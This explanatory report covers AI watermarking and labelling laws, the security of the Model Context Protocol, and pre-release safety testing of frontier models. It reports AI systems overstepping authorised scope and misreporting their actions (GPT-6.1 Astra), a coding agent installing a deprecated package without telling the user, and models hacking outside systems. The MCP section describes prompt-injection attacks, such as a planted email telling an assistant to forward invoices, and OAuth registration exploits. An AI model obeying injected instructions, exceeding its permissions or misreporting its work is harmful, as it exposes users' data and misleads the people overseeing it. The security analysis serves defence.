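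Platforms also tend to delete the records. In a 2025 *Washington Post* test, summarised by the AI Incident Database, no platform kept the Content Credentials on an uploaded video. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, most of the metadata had gone, but Google's and OpenAI's detection tools could still find the signals they are built to detect. This is good evidence for using hidden watermarks alongside signed records. Studies listed in *The Birthmark Standard* (2026) describe how many platforms have long removed metadata from photographs, partly because it can reveal private details, so platforms didn't necessarily delete the records to hide AI content.

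Labels are often missing from realistic fakes, where they matter most. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts by searching for terms such as "war", "flood" and "trump", along with some terms about AI, and examined 500 of them closely. Among the posts from the non-AI searches, they identified 43 deepfakes, which they define as generated or manipulated images and videos that could pass for real. Only 14 of these had a platform label. The true rate could be higher or lower, because the sample was small and the researchers may have missed the most convincing fakes. They classified five posts as real or unclear that the platform had labelled as AI.

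A label can also be easy to miss. On Instagram, 40 percent of the AI labels in the full collection appeared only in the post's description, where viewers have to tap to find them. These hidden labels may be little more useful than the certificate grades that web users never noticed.

Platforms and creators have a commercial reason to keep labels discreet. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which people engaged less with posts labelled as AI-generated. Other studies they cite found that labels can make people more likely to believe misleading AI content that has no label, so patchy labelling can do harm beyond leaving some content unmarked.

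### Labelling laws

China, the EU and California now require marking, with different rules for developers, platforms and device makers.

| Law | Who must act | Main duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | AI services and platforms | Visible labels and hidden metadata; platforms must check for them | 1 September 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI developers | Machine-readable marks on generated images, audio, video and text | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
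| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Organisations and professionals that publish deepfakes | Visible disclosure | 2 August 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Developers of large AI services | Hidden marks in images, video and audio, and a free detection tool | 2 August 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Large platforms | Display origin records and avoid removing them | 1 January 2027 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Camera and phone makers | Offer origin records on new devices | 1 January 2028 |

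California's duties for developers were due to start on 1 January 2026, but a second law, AB 853, postponed them by seven months and added the duties for platforms and device makers. The EU gave older systems four extra months, which ended on 2 December 2026. As of 5 December, it is too early to judge how well developers have complied. A company that breaks the EU rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka.

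The AI Act's marking duty does not apply to social platforms. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society and lists labels as one possible measure. The AI Act also exempts people who post deepfakes in a purely personal capacity, an exemption that probably covers much of what appears on social media.

### Did the law change what developers do?

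EU rules almost certainly led OpenAI to watermark text. OpenAI had kept its earlier watermark unreleased for years, but on 5 October 2026 it announced that it would start marking text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for users in the EU. The title of the announcement, *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), makes the reason plain. Outside the EU, Rijo reports, ChatGPT's text stays unmarked, and companies that build on OpenAI's models can choose whether to turn the watermark on. California's Act doesn't cover text, so it gave OpenAI no reason to extend the watermark to Americans. The law in each place also determined how Google treated users' browser opt-out signals.

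Anthropic also says it introduced its text watermark to comply with the AI Act. It signed the EU's code of practice on marking in July 2026, along with about 190 others, and decided to mark text from new Claude models worldwide. Lawyers at Barnes & Thornburg note that users can't turn the watermark off and that Anthropic first disclosed it on a help page. They take this as a sign that the company saw the watermark as a compliance measure, not a selling point.

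The EU rule reached Claude users in other countries partly because Anthropic, by its own account, does not yet have a lasting way to limit the watermark by region. It says it is still looking at other approaches. If it finds one that works, and customers outside the EU object to the watermark, it will have a reason to follow OpenAI.

The evidence is less clear for images. Google and OpenAI marked their images well before August 2026, although they could anticipate the law. Platforms have improved their labelling without a direct duty to label, and YouTube's labelling rose sharply after the company introduced its own detection system in May 2026. Rijsbosch and colleagues think wider marking under the AI Act may have contributed to the improvement across platforms, but their audit can't separate the effect of that marking from the effect of the platforms' own work.

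Experts quoted by Information Age expect some users to avoid marked models altogether, which is easy because anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the watermark out. A legal duty to mark text removes most of the disadvantage that OpenAI feared in 2023, since its main commercial rivals must comply too, but it does much less to stop people who are determined to deceive.

### Objections from writers and readers

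Some writers object to any interference with their text. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic's ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) argues that a writing tool should not sacrifice any clarity or meaning to embed hidden clues. Aaronson replies that a model already picks its answer at random from a vast number of about equally good ones, which leaves plenty of room to hide a pattern. Google's ratings support him on average quality. They can't rule out that watermarking made some individual sentences worse, but that can't be ruled out for ordinary random choice either.

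The risk of false accusations is more serious. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 short passages, of which ChatGPT wrote 100. At OpenAI's published rates for 200 tokens, the detector would flag about 80 of the ChatGPT passages and 9 of the 900 that students wrote. About one accusation in ten would be wrong. Longer texts reduce this problem because they allow a stricter threshold. In the green-list example, an 800-word essay with 65 percent green words has a *z* of 8.5, which practically never happens by chance.

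A real watermark can be misleading, however long the text is. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that companies using Claude to tidy or translate their own press releases could mark them as AI text. Anthropic replies that light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected, but confirms that a translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word. A student who writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it could therefore fail a check for AI writing. OpenAI described a similar fear in 2024. Anthropic calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive" in a statement quoted by CREATe, a copyright research centre.

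Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation, and OpenAI's text detector reports only whether it finds a mark. Signed photographs raise a harder privacy problem, because a record of which device took a picture, and when, could expose a source or a protester. *The Birthmark Standard* proposes a photo authentication method meant to protect the photographer's privacy.

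Most people still find it difficult to check for marks. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen AI companies, found six, and fooled all but one of them. OpenAI gives its text detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing missed watermarks and false positives, and Anthropic also limits access to eligible organisations. A public detector would also let anyone keep editing a text until the mark disappeared. But readers who want to know whether AI wrote an article can't use restricted detectors, and they would need a separate one for each company. A study for the European Commission (May 2026) made a shared method of detection one of its five criteria for judging text marks, and concluded that existing techniques were promising but needed more work.

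## Security in the protocols that connect AI agents to tools

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses a series of actions, such as searching a mailbox or editing a company's code, and carries them out through other software. Protective features limit what an agent can access and whose instructions it follows. The people who adopt these features are mostly software developers, but a missing feature mainly harms the people whose mail or data the agent can access.

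### A shared format for tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a standard way to connect agents to tools. A tool's owner provides an MCP server, a program that lists the actions it offers, such as creating a calendar event, and the information each one needs. The AI application contains an MCP client, which passes this list to the model. When the model picks an action, the client sends the request to the server and returns the result to the model. This shared format reduces the code needed to connect 10 applications to 100 tools from as many as 1,000 separate pieces to 110.

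OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and Google and Amazon also back it. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers by February 2026, 15 months after MCP's release. The internet took about two decades to connect a similar number of computers.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 28,715 potential MCP servers on the public internet, but only 7,973 worked as MCP servers when the researchers contacted them. The search could not detect servers that run on users' own computers, so these figures aren't comparable with counts that include them. MCP has grown quickly. By July 2026, developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

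### Prompt injection

A language model receives the user's request and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts are instructions. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in something the agent will read, which is called prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise new emails, and one of them contains a line telling AI assistants to forward recent invoices to an outside address. If the model follows that line and has a tool for sending mail, it sends the invoices to the attacker. Attackers can also put such instructions in a tool's description, which the client gives to the model along with the list of actions.

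A malicious tool can do harm without misleading the model. An unofficial MCP server for Postmark, an email service, worked as expected through 15 versions before its developer added hidden code that copied users' emails to an outside server.

The danger increases with the number of connections, because text from one server can affect how the agent uses another. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) reports a test by the security company Palo Alto Networks in which 78.3 percent of attacks succeeded against an agent connected to five servers. The test used one laboratory set-up, so the figure doesn't show how often real attackers succeed.

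### Adding security after release

Anthropic first designed MCP to connect one application to a server on the same computer. Checking identities seemed less important in that setting, as it had on the early internet. Once companies started offering MCP servers over the internet, the protocol needed a way to check who was connecting.

| Version | Main change to access control |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None; each developer decides |
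| March 2025 | Optional authorisation, using the OAuth standard |
| June 2025 | Measures to stop a malicious server from obtaining access meant for another service |
| November 2025 | A new way for applications to identify themselves, with the old one kept as a fallback |
| July 2026 | The old way marked for removal; clients must check which login service has replied, if the reply names it |

OAuth lets a user give an application limited access to an account without handing over the password. The application first registers with the account's login service and supplies a return address, where the service sends a one-time code after the user approves. The application then exchanges the code for access. Developers traditionally register their applications by hand, but an MCP server may have to deal with many unfamiliar AI applications. MCP therefore relied on dynamic client registration, which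 lets an application register itself.

Many login services let anyone register an application with any return address. An attacker could register their own address and send the victim a link to the genuine login page. If the victim approved the request, the service sent the attacker a code they could use to get into the victim's account. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers and found flaws in dynamic registration, such as this one, in 96.6 percent of them. All 119 had at least one security flaw.

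Bucknall and colleagues cite the 96.6 percent as a result for servers that use authorisation, but the original study tested only those that offered dynamic registration. It also excluded 316 of these, probably among the better protected, because strict company access controls prevented testing. The study is good evidence that developers found dynamic registration hard to get right, but it doesn't establish how common the flaws are across all MCP servers.

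A simpler failure was far more common, with 3,233 of the 7,973 working servers (about 41 percent) letting anyone use their tools without logging in. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 internal business records, including customers' names and addresses.

With the replacement for dynamic registration, an application identifies itself by a web address where its developer publishes the permitted return addresses. An attacker can't add an address to another developer's page. But the old method remains available for login services that don't support the new one. The earliest it can be removed from the specification is 28 July 2027. Model Context Protocol's *Spec feature lifecycle and deprecation* requires at least twelve months' notice before a feature is removed, or 90 days if the feature poses an active security risk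 that nobody can fix in place. Removal is optional even after the notice period, and a server that already uses the old method can keep using it.

The need for compatibility also weakens the newest check. Clients must verify the name of the login service that sent a reply, but only if the reply includes one (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). The specification recommends but does not require that login services include their names. A client that rejected every unnamed reply would cut its users off from services that had not updated. For the same reason, internet providers can't reject every unsigned domain name.

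The July 2026 version also created some new risks. Servers no longer have to remember a conversation between requests, which makes them cheaper to run, but clients may have to carry that information instead. An attacker who alters it could take over a task, according to research by Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, reported in SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026).

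### The dispute over local servers

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April 2026, describes a weakness in how clients start servers on the user's computer. The client runs a command from its settings, and MCP's official software kits pass that command to the operating system without checking it. Anyone who can change the settings can therefore run any program. OX used this weakness to run commands on six live services.

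OX asked Anthropic to change the kits so that clients would start only servers with a verified description (a manifest) or run only commands on an approved list. Anthropic refused, replying that the design "does represent a secure default", as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*. The maintainers hold that application developers must keep untrusted input out of the settings. Model Context Protocol's security policy now warns that the kits' connection to local servers "is not a sandbox", meaning it does not limit what a server can do.

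Anthropic has a point, because the function is meant to start programs, and the vulnerability arises when applications let outsiders choose which ones. But a change in the official kits would have reached every application that adopted the updated kits, while Anthropic's approach relies on each developer to notice and fix the problem. OX listed ten products with this kind of vulnerability and marked only three as patched.

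The manifest would also have made work for other people. Bucknall and colleagues point out that it would have broken the way every existing local server starts until the server's developer published a manifest and client developers added support for it. An approved list would probably have broken fewer servers, but it would have protected users less. Attackers could get round such a list in one of the ten products. OX also sells software that detects this problem. Its headline figure of up to 200,000 vulnerable installations is an estimate, and it found about 7,000 on the public internet.

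### Is MCP building up a security debt?

Bucknall and colleagues argue that MCP could repeat the history of HTTPS, DNSSEC and RPKI, whose adoption lagged years behind the technology. As more people use a protocol, changing it breaks more software, and a safer version can face a coordination problem. They call the resulting backlog a security debt. They acknowledge that they "do not empirically establish any existing security deficit in MCP", so their argument is a forecast based on a comparison with earlier protocols.

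Some evidence for the forecast came the following month. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) describes research by Glow Labs, a security group, on sessions in which coding agents installed or suggested abandoned servers. In 98 percent of those sessions, the server's name apparently came from the model's training data. One of the servers controls a web browser and has a flaw that lets a prompt injection run any command on the developer's computer. Its maintainers stopped supporting the server in May 2025 and won't fix the flaw.

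The packages that Glow Labs counted have been downloaded more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, though many of those downloads may come from automated systems. Nobody has yet seen an attack that uses these flaws. The finding still reveals a source of security debt that the internet did not have, because models now spread old software by choosing packages from memory. In one session, the agent looked up the package, received a deprecation notice, and installed the package anyway without telling the user.

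A Glow researcher told Zorz that a fix by the makers of coding agents "works only if every harness does it". (A harness is the software around the model that runs its actions.) Protecting everybody does require every harness to have the fix. But a company that blocks abandoned servers in its own product protects its own customers immediately, whatever its competitors do, so this is not a coordination problem.

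The same distinction weakens part of the wider argument. A business that adds a login to its MCP server protects its own data from the first day, even if no other server has one. Bucknall and colleagues have a stronger case with verified servers. If few servers have passed a check, a client that refuses the rest loses most of its tools, so it has to accept unverified servers until enough of them have passed.

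MCP's maintainers can also still make disruptive changes. Kale (2026) reports in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July 2026 version removed the sessions earlier versions relied on, and that the four official kits in the top support tier worked with the new version by the end of the first day. Support in a kit doesn't mean that developers have updated their servers. The maintainers acknowledge in their deprecation policy that the project has no shared data on which features people use, so they can't easily tell how many servers still need updating.

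### Where the comparison with the internet fails

Prompt injection has no complete technical fix, so a rule requiring every known protection would still leave some of the risk in place. A login identifies the agent that is connecting but doesn't stop it from following an attacker's instructions. Web encryption was different, because engineers had a working version by the late 1990s and the remaining problem was getting site owners to use it.

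On the other hand, developers replace their models every few months. Bucknall and colleagues contrast this with the human gullibility that phishing exploits, which hardly changes. A company that trains a model to resist injection better can protect all users of its hosted product at once, without asking thousands of server owners to do anything. But a new model may have new weaknesses, so the remaining risk is harder to predict than it was for internet protocols.

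Ordinary access controls are useful in the meantime. An agent that can read a mailbox but not send from it can't email the invoices to anyone, even if it tries to follow a hidden instruction to do so. Dhamsania cites a comparison based on guidance the US National Security Agency published in May 2026. The comparison found that only two of ten risk categories on a widely used list concern the text an agent reads. The other eight concern matters such as passwords, permissions and identity, for which established methods exist. But the count doesn't show which categories cause the most harm.

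### Who governs MCP

In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic had founded it with OpenAI, Google and other companies under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Eight companies hold the top class of membership, the most the charter allows: Amazon's AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one member of the governing board and one member of the technical committee. The next class of members shares a single board seat, and other members have none.

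Two lead maintainers, appointed for life, have the final say over MCP itself, while six core maintainers make most technical decisions. Other contributors have no way to remove the leaders. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, the internet's main standards body, a committee of ten randomly chosen participants fills many of the senior posts. Participants can also petition to recall a leader.

This concentration of power could help security or hurt it. A small group can push through a disruptive improvement that a large committee would argue over for years, as the July 2026 version suggests. It can also reject a protection that would be costly for its members' employers. Bucknall and colleagues don't claim that anyone has abused this power, and the dispute with OX is poor evidence of abuse, because Anthropic had a defensible technical reason to refuse.

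### Possible gatekeepers

The official registry of MCP servers, which Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft support, would be an obvious place to set conditions, but so far it sets few. It verifies publishers' names through the domain name system and removes malware, but Model Context Protocol's *Moderation policy* lists "servers with security vulnerabilities" among the things it won't remove. The registry is still in preview and leaves stricter checks to other catalogues. OX got a test entry for a malicious server into nine of the 11 registries it tried.

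Smaller catalogues can be more selective. Docker, a company that makes software for running programs in isolation, signs servers in its catalogue and ties each entry to a particular version of the source code. A change like the one in the Postmark server would then have to appear in a visible update, although somebody would still have to spot the malicious code. Anthropic's directory for Claude lists over 950 servers, which millions of people use every day. Few developers would want to lose access to that many users, so the directory's entry conditions could matter more than rules in a registry that anyone can bypass.

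The official software kits reach a larger group of developers. Since July 2026, kits in the top tier have had to mark outdated features in their next release, and the policy recommends that they also show a warning when a program uses one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest adding a default warning whenever an agent connects to an unverified server, as browsers do for unencrypted sites. MCP would first need an agreed way to verify servers, and as of October 2026 the specification still lacked many critical security features. Developers who don't use an official kit would not get the warnings.

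Large buyers can act without waiting for the protocol to change. Microsoft recommends placing a gateway, a checkpoint that all requests pass through, in front of a company's MCP servers. The gateway rejects requests without valid credentials and raises an alarm if a tool's definition changes. According to Dhamsania, the National Security Agency's guidance also favours central checks over trusting each server separately. Neither is mandatory, but a company that follows this advice gets most of the benefit even if no other company does. SSH spread through organisations in the same way. Someone who connects an agent to a few servers at home has no IT department to set up a gateway, so they depend on the defaults that the agent's developer chose.

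## Safety testing before frontier models are released

While putting a gateway in front of its AI agents protects a company's own data, cancelling a dangerous AI model mostly protects other people and means giving up the sales. Even so, the leading developers now routinely test their frontier models (the most capable models of their time) before release, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic held models back.

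Some tests measure how much a model could help someone who wants to cause harm. Testers may ask it to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer system, or check whether it helps novices plan laboratory work. Alignment tests examine how the model behaves, for example whether it oversteps its instructions or misreports what it has done. The developer compares the results with thresholds it set in advance. If a model crosses one, the developer has to add safeguards, such as misuse filters or better protection against theft, before releasing the model or sometimes before using it internally.

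Testing takes staff, computing power and perhaps a few weeks. Holding back a finished model costs far more, because rivals keep selling theirs. A company can therefore adopt a testing policy fairly cheaply and not find out whether it is willing to hold back a model until one fails the tests.

### From company policy to law

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company borrowed the idea of graded safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and promised to stop training more capable models if the safeguards for the next level weren't ready. OpenAI published a draft of a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework, that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

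Governments were also pushing for this, so it may not have been imitation alone. The UK had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. There was no penalty for breaking the promise. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies, at a time when twenty had signed the commitments.

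Legislators then turned parts of these promises into duties.

| Rule | Start | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Test the most powerful models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
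| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each model, to use outside evaluators in many cases, and to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

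The laws probably most affect when companies publish safety information and how complete it is. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing its safety documentation. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without any, then published a report the following month. California now requires large developers to publish a report no later than the day they release a new model.

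But the California law largely holds a company to its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cyber capability. According to *Fortune*, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods. Because the law punishes companies for breaking commitments they choose themselves, it gives them a reason to commit to less. The EU's rule is stronger on this point because it requires developers to reduce severe risks regardless of their own policies.

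Stricter versions of both state laws failed. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban as part of the RAISE Act, but the governor's amendments removed it. The requirements that became law are close to what the leading companies were already doing, so the companies that had lagged behind have to change the most.

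The *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 showed a wide gap between companies. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, had asked outside experts to grade eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba a D−. That summer's edition had found that only the top three reported substantial testing for abilities that could help with large-scale harm, such as biological or cyber attacks. The grades predate the 2026 laws and models, and they reward disclosure, so a company that tests in private would score badly. They still suggest that about two years of publicity, summits and the leaders' example had not brought most developers up to the leaders' level.

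### Promises that depend on rivals

Several of these policies contain a clause that lets the company relax its rules if a competitor releases a riskier model. Under the clause OpenAI added in April 2025, it may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

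Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause in a footnote, along with a promise to tell the US government that regulation was needed. Google DeepMind described its safeguards partly as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if other developers adopted them too.

The reasoning behind these clauses is sound but incomplete. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from an unguarded model, a second company that withholds its guarded model loses customers and prevents little harm. But the company making this judgment profits from relaxing its rules. The clauses can also set off a chain in which one company relaxes its rules because of a reckless rival, and a third then uses both to justify relaxing its own. OpenAI's condition that it stay stricter than the rival slows this down but doesn't prevent it.

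In the adoption model, such a clause makes a company's promise depend on *x*, the share of competitors that have adopted the same practice. The promise is firm only while every competitor keeps its own.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy the promise to stop training if its safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic had introduced this kind of policy less than two and a half years earlier, and the promise was its most demanding part. The new policy separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take together. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

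### The models held back in 2026

OpenAI was the first to slow down that summer. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks to improve its isolation and monitoring. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In OpenAI's framework, a model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

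Anthropic did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported later that month that Anthropic still insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. OpenAI resumed its largest training run on 28 August and launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, initially for a limited set of organisations. Only a small group of trusted testers had access to the strongest cyber capabilities (Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). The tests changed who got the model and what protections it had, but delayed it by only weeks.

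On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar' for Safety*). The model had been due to power ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope, and the other tested whether it accurately reported its actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

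This is the clearest case of a company giving up a planned product because of an alignment test, but it is weaker evidence that companies will do so to protect outsiders. These faults would have hurt OpenAI's customers too, since a business doesn't want a coding agent that oversteps its instructions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI was also under pressure at the time. The day after it confirmed the decision, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The gap in OpenAI's product line was also short, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

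Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for scrapping the model but argued that a private company should not make that decision. If OpenAI had released the model instead, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI for the model's test results.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted by StanislavKrym, 2026, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

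Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities worldwide by a median of only two to three days, although he thought his group's model gave a slightly low estimate. Anthropic lost much less than six weeks of progress because its other research continued during the pause.

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to research better ones. Lifland expects this to matter more, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors and the wait would slow every round. If the wait applied throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, he estimates that it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges.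 Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, favours a pause in AI research as soon as possible.

The forecast measures delay, which was not the main purpose of the six weeks. If they make the model harder to steal or less likely to deceive its users, they could be worth a good deal without changing any date. But they show why a single company can do little to change the pace of the whole field, however much it is willing to lose.

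### Why competitors can't simply agree

In the adoption model, competitors can sometimes solve this kind of problem by acting on the same date, as website operators did with IPv6. Enabling IPv6 together didn't reduce anyone's sales, but AI companies that agree to slow down are agreeing to delay products. US antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors to restrict what they sell.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei publicly called for slower AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk expressed general support. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI, claiming that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

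Older rulings help each side. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar conduct by competitors is not enough without facts that suggest an agreement. Public statements of support for a policy don't look much like an agreement. But if the subscribers can show that there was an agreement, good intentions may not excuse it. In 1978 the same court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, the society argued, low bids would lead to unsafe structures.

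Even a weak lawsuit can discourage companies from discussing the details that a joint slowdown would need, such as which training runs to delay and for how long. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that slowed every company down would avoid the problem, because obeying a law is not an agreement with competitors.

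The White House tried something in between, a one-page accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu describes it as formal self-regulation, and Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start". The accord gives the companies political cover for talking about safety, but they can ignore it without breaking the law.

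### Leading by example or by law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a careful company can lead its rivals to be more careful too, which he calls a "Race to the Top". His best example is hiring. When a recruit has chosen Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

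This is a real incentive, since AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. In the adoption model, it adds to *v*, the benefit a company gets even if nobody else adopts. But Amodei offers only his own experience as evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) suspects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that some candidates praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired, which would lead other companies to overestimate its importance. He also objects that Anthropic has to compete at the frontier to set this example, and so speeds up the race it wants to slow. Amodei concedes this tension.

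The record partly fits his theory. Rivals published similar policies soon after Anthropic did, and governments were also asking for them. But in 2026, OpenAI became the first big company to pause training over safety, at a time when Anthropic saw no need to slow down. The leading companies seem to react to dangerous results in their own labs at least as much as to each other's example.

Amodei no longer thinks setting an example is enough. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports his warning that one company that doesn't follow safety practices could endanger the public even if most others do. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing by the government or licensed outside testers, and evaluators inside each company. The government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.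 A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one. Lifland estimates that such a wait, if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. It argues that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI's acceleration. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they didn't ask for a slowdown itself.

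David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, gives two arguments against such a law. In September he pointed out that companies worried about the pace can slow down without the government's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). Two of them did, but his point doesn't address the employees' argument that each company loses ground by slowing down alone.

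Sacks's second argument is that Amodei's plan is "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from new ones. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he is quoted as saying that the plan would create "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". Fixed costs do take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A testing programme that costs $10 million a year is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, and half the revenue of one with sales of $20 million. Sacks adds that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

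How much of a problem this is depends on whom the law covers. Amodei writes about frontier models and the companies that make them, and the main duties in California's law apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with enormous amounts of computing power. A threshold like that exempts almost every start-up. It also leaves out smaller models that anyone can download and alter. VandeHei and Allen note that these models have long worried safety advocates.

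Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, fears the opposite kind of capture. He wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. His concern has some support. In October, *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and it would have overridden some state laws. So incumbents may have more to gain from weak rules that displace strong ones than from expensive rules that shut out start-ups.

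Amodei has since admitted, in a post on 7 December, that the company should not have presented the text as a seemingly complete bill and that its clause on state laws was too broad. He promised to support bills that include his five principles and to treat federal rules mainly as a minimum that states can exceed. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reproduced the post in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026).

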